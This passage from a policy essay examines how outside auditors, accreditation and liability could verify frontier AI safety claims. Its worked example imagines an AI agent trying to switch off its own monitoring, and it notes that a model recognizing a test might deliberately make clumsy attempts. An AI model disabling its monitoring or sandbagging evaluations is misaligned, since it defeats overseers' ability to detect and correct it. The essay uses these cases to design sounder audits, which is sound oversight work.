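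The government could also do the assessments itself. Commenting on an earlier policy blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that this could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier companies. Companies would no longer pay their own assessors, but the assessments would depend heavily on one agency's staff and methods. If the agency lacked the capacity to examine every release, its approval would mean little, as the SEC's thin reviews before Enron's collapse showed.

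### Assurance levels and accreditation

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident readers can be in an audit's findings. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At level 2, they get more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organization more broadly. At level 4, they should be able to rule out serious deception by the company.

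Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The levels would make reliance visible, but they measure the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the model. A thorough level 2 audit could conclude that a model is dangerous. Readers could easily mistake a high level for a finding that the model is safe, as people at Grenfell Tower took a good rating of a panel's surface as approval of the whole wall.

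Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. To keep auditors honest, they recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government approval of its standards and power to withdraw accreditation. The evidence on PCAOB inspections makes this one of the better-supported proposals. But PCAOB inspectors mostly read files, and an inspector of AI audits who did the same could miss a fault in the test itself.

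Their proposals would also create work for some of the contributors, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), the start-up and some current and former employees of frontier AI companies help fund AVERI, the nonprofit that Brundage leads. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose ties of this kind, though the ties don't make the proposals wrong.

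Langenbucher would rely on accreditation instead of strict liability, which makes a gatekeeper pay for harm even if it was careful. In theory, strict liability gives gatekeepers the right incentive because they bear the cost of every failure. But financial gatekeepers usually work with settled rules, while standards for AI are still changing, so a careful reviewer could face a huge claim for missing something that nobody yet knew how to test.

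Her alternative is to check reviewers' independence and competence in advance, as the EU does with the bodies that certify products. Reviewers would disclose their testing methods in general terms and issue short certificates or scores for individual clients. The client would also need something like an audit committee that could translate between lawyers and engineers. Checking reviewers in advance would help exclude incompetent ones, but it gives competent ones little reason to work hard on any particular case. Liability for carelessness, as in Section 11, could give them that reason without punishing careful reviewers who were unlucky.

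### Separating facts from judgment

Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private verifier would have to make that judgment as well as examine the safeguards. Two honest verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk, and no backcheck could resolve that disagreement.

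One remedy is to have different people do the testing and the judging. Testers would report facts, such as how often a safeguard failed under stated conditions, and someone else would judge whether the whole case was good enough. Other testers could repeat the measurements. The judge would not have to defend its own tests, and the testers would have less to gain from a favorable verdict if the company neither chose them nor controlled their pay. Gujarat divided the work this way, with the colleges measuring pollution and the regulator deciding which plants to punish.

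A reviewer that judges facts gathered by another may ask too little about them, as Standard & Poor's did with Enron. It would therefore need the power to order more tests and a duty to investigate red flags, like the one the WorldCom underwriters had. I know of no experiment that has compared this arrangement with a single reviewer who both gathers the facts and judges them.

### One safety claim and three reviewers

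Suppose an AI company claims that if one of its AI agents tries to switch off its own monitoring, staff will find out within an hour at least 99% of the time. Three reviewers finish examining the claim on January 1. One of them, the outside evaluator, is the lead reviewer and signs the overall conclusion.

| | Company safety team | Outside evaluator | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of monitoring | Partner who signs the report | Director of the test |
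| Tested | The alarm, against 40 known methods of switching off monitoring | The alarm, in 1,000 attempts that include new methods | Whether monitoring is running on 1,000 of the company's computers, chosen at random |
| Taken on trust | The 40 methods include the important ones | Monitoring covers every computer, and the agents tried their hardest | The company's list of computers is complete |
| Expires | June 30, or when the monitoring software changes | March 31, or when the company deploys a new model | June 30, or when the company opens a new data center |

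The evaluator finds that staff notice 992 of the 1,000 attempts, or 99.2%. The institute finds monitoring on 993 of the 1,000 computers, or 99.3%. Both figures are above 99%, so each reviewer could truthfully report that its part had passed. But staff can't notice attempts on unmonitored computers. If agents are equally likely to make an attempt on any computer, staff will notice about 0.992 × 0.993, or 98.5%, of attempts. The company's claim is false, but only somebody responsible for the whole conclusion has a clear duty to multiply the two figures.

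The evaluator also has to examine what each reviewer took on trust. It used new methods to test the company's assumption about the 40 known ones, and the institute tested whether monitoring covered the computers. Nobody tested whether the list of computers was complete or whether the agents tried their hardest. The evaluator could check the list against electricity bills and purchase records. Checking the agents' effort would be harder, because a model that recognizes a test might deliberately make clumsy attempts.

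Like the lead auditor, the evaluator can find another way to test the assumption, qualify its conclusion or refuse to sign. A qualified conclusion might be that staff notice about 98.5% of attempts like those the agents made in testing, but that nobody knows whether they would notice a more determined attempt.

If the company deploys a new model on February 10, the evaluator's finding expires that day. The institute's count of monitored computers is still valid, so the institute doesn't have to repeat it. But the overall claim lapses, because nobody has tested the alarm against the new model. This rule would have to apply only to important changes, or it would be unworkable for a company that updates its models every week. The FRONTIER Act leaves the regulator to define which changes count.

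The company would remain responsible for the claim and for any harm its agents did. The institute would be responsible for mistakes in its count, and the evaluator for mistakes in the overall conclusion. If the institute had counted carelessly, the evaluator would have a defense only if it had no reason to doubt the count.

### Can scope limits become excuses?

A reviewer can use scope limits to avoid difficult work. FREP, the German panel that examined Wirecard's accounts, cited the limits of its powers but kept the case, and nobody else did the work it left undone. The WorldCom banks similarly asked the court to judge their checks on the quarterly accounts separately from the rest of their investigation. Judge Cote objected that this "balkanizes the task of due diligence".

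Readers may also ignore a clear limit. Comfort letters had to explain that a review was much narrower than an audit, yet WorldCom's banks wanted to treat the two as almost equivalent.

A scope limit is useful only if it changes what somebody has to do next. In the worked example, every untested assumption goes to the lead reviewer, who cannot give an unqualified conclusion until somebody has dealt with it. Important limits should also appear in the sentence that states the conclusion, not only in an appendix.

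A reviewer that must disclose the limits of its work can still list 50 of them to protect itself. Requiring it to identify the limit most likely to change the conclusion would help, although that also takes judgment. Disclosure is easier for financial auditors, who can state that another firm audited 30% of the assets. There is no comparable unit for how much of an AI safety argument rests on trust. Assurance levels are a rough attempt to supply one.

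### Would the other reviewers slacken?

Naming a lead reviewer gives the other reviewers an excuse to check less carefully. In Diekmann's experiment with pairs, checking cost one player much more than the other, and 81% of the players with the higher cost left it to their partner. At Grenfell Tower, the architect testified that building control was "primarily responsible" for confirming compliance.

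Having one reviewer take the lead may be worthwhile even if the others then check less carefully. Three half-hearted reviewers who each independently miss half of all serious problems together let 1 in 8 through. If one of them takes the lead and misses only 1 in 10, while the other two check as before, 1 in 40 get through. If the other two stop checking completely, 1 in 10 get through, which is still fewer than 1 in 8.

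Giving each reviewer a different part of the claim to check reduces the temptation to rely on the others, because nobody else will check that part. Each reviewer also needs to face a penalty for its own careless work, whatever the lead reviewer does. Section 11 of the Securities Act works this way, since an underwriter can be liable even when the auditor made the original mistake. The FRONTIER Act's immunity for verifiers removes much of that pressure, so regulators would have to replace it by repeating each reviewer's tests at random and imposing consequences for bad results.

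The calculation also depends on having a good lead reviewer. If the others stop checking and the lead misses more than 1 problem in 8, the public would be safer with the three half-hearted reviewers. Letting the company choose its lead is especially risky because it may prefer one that misses many problems.
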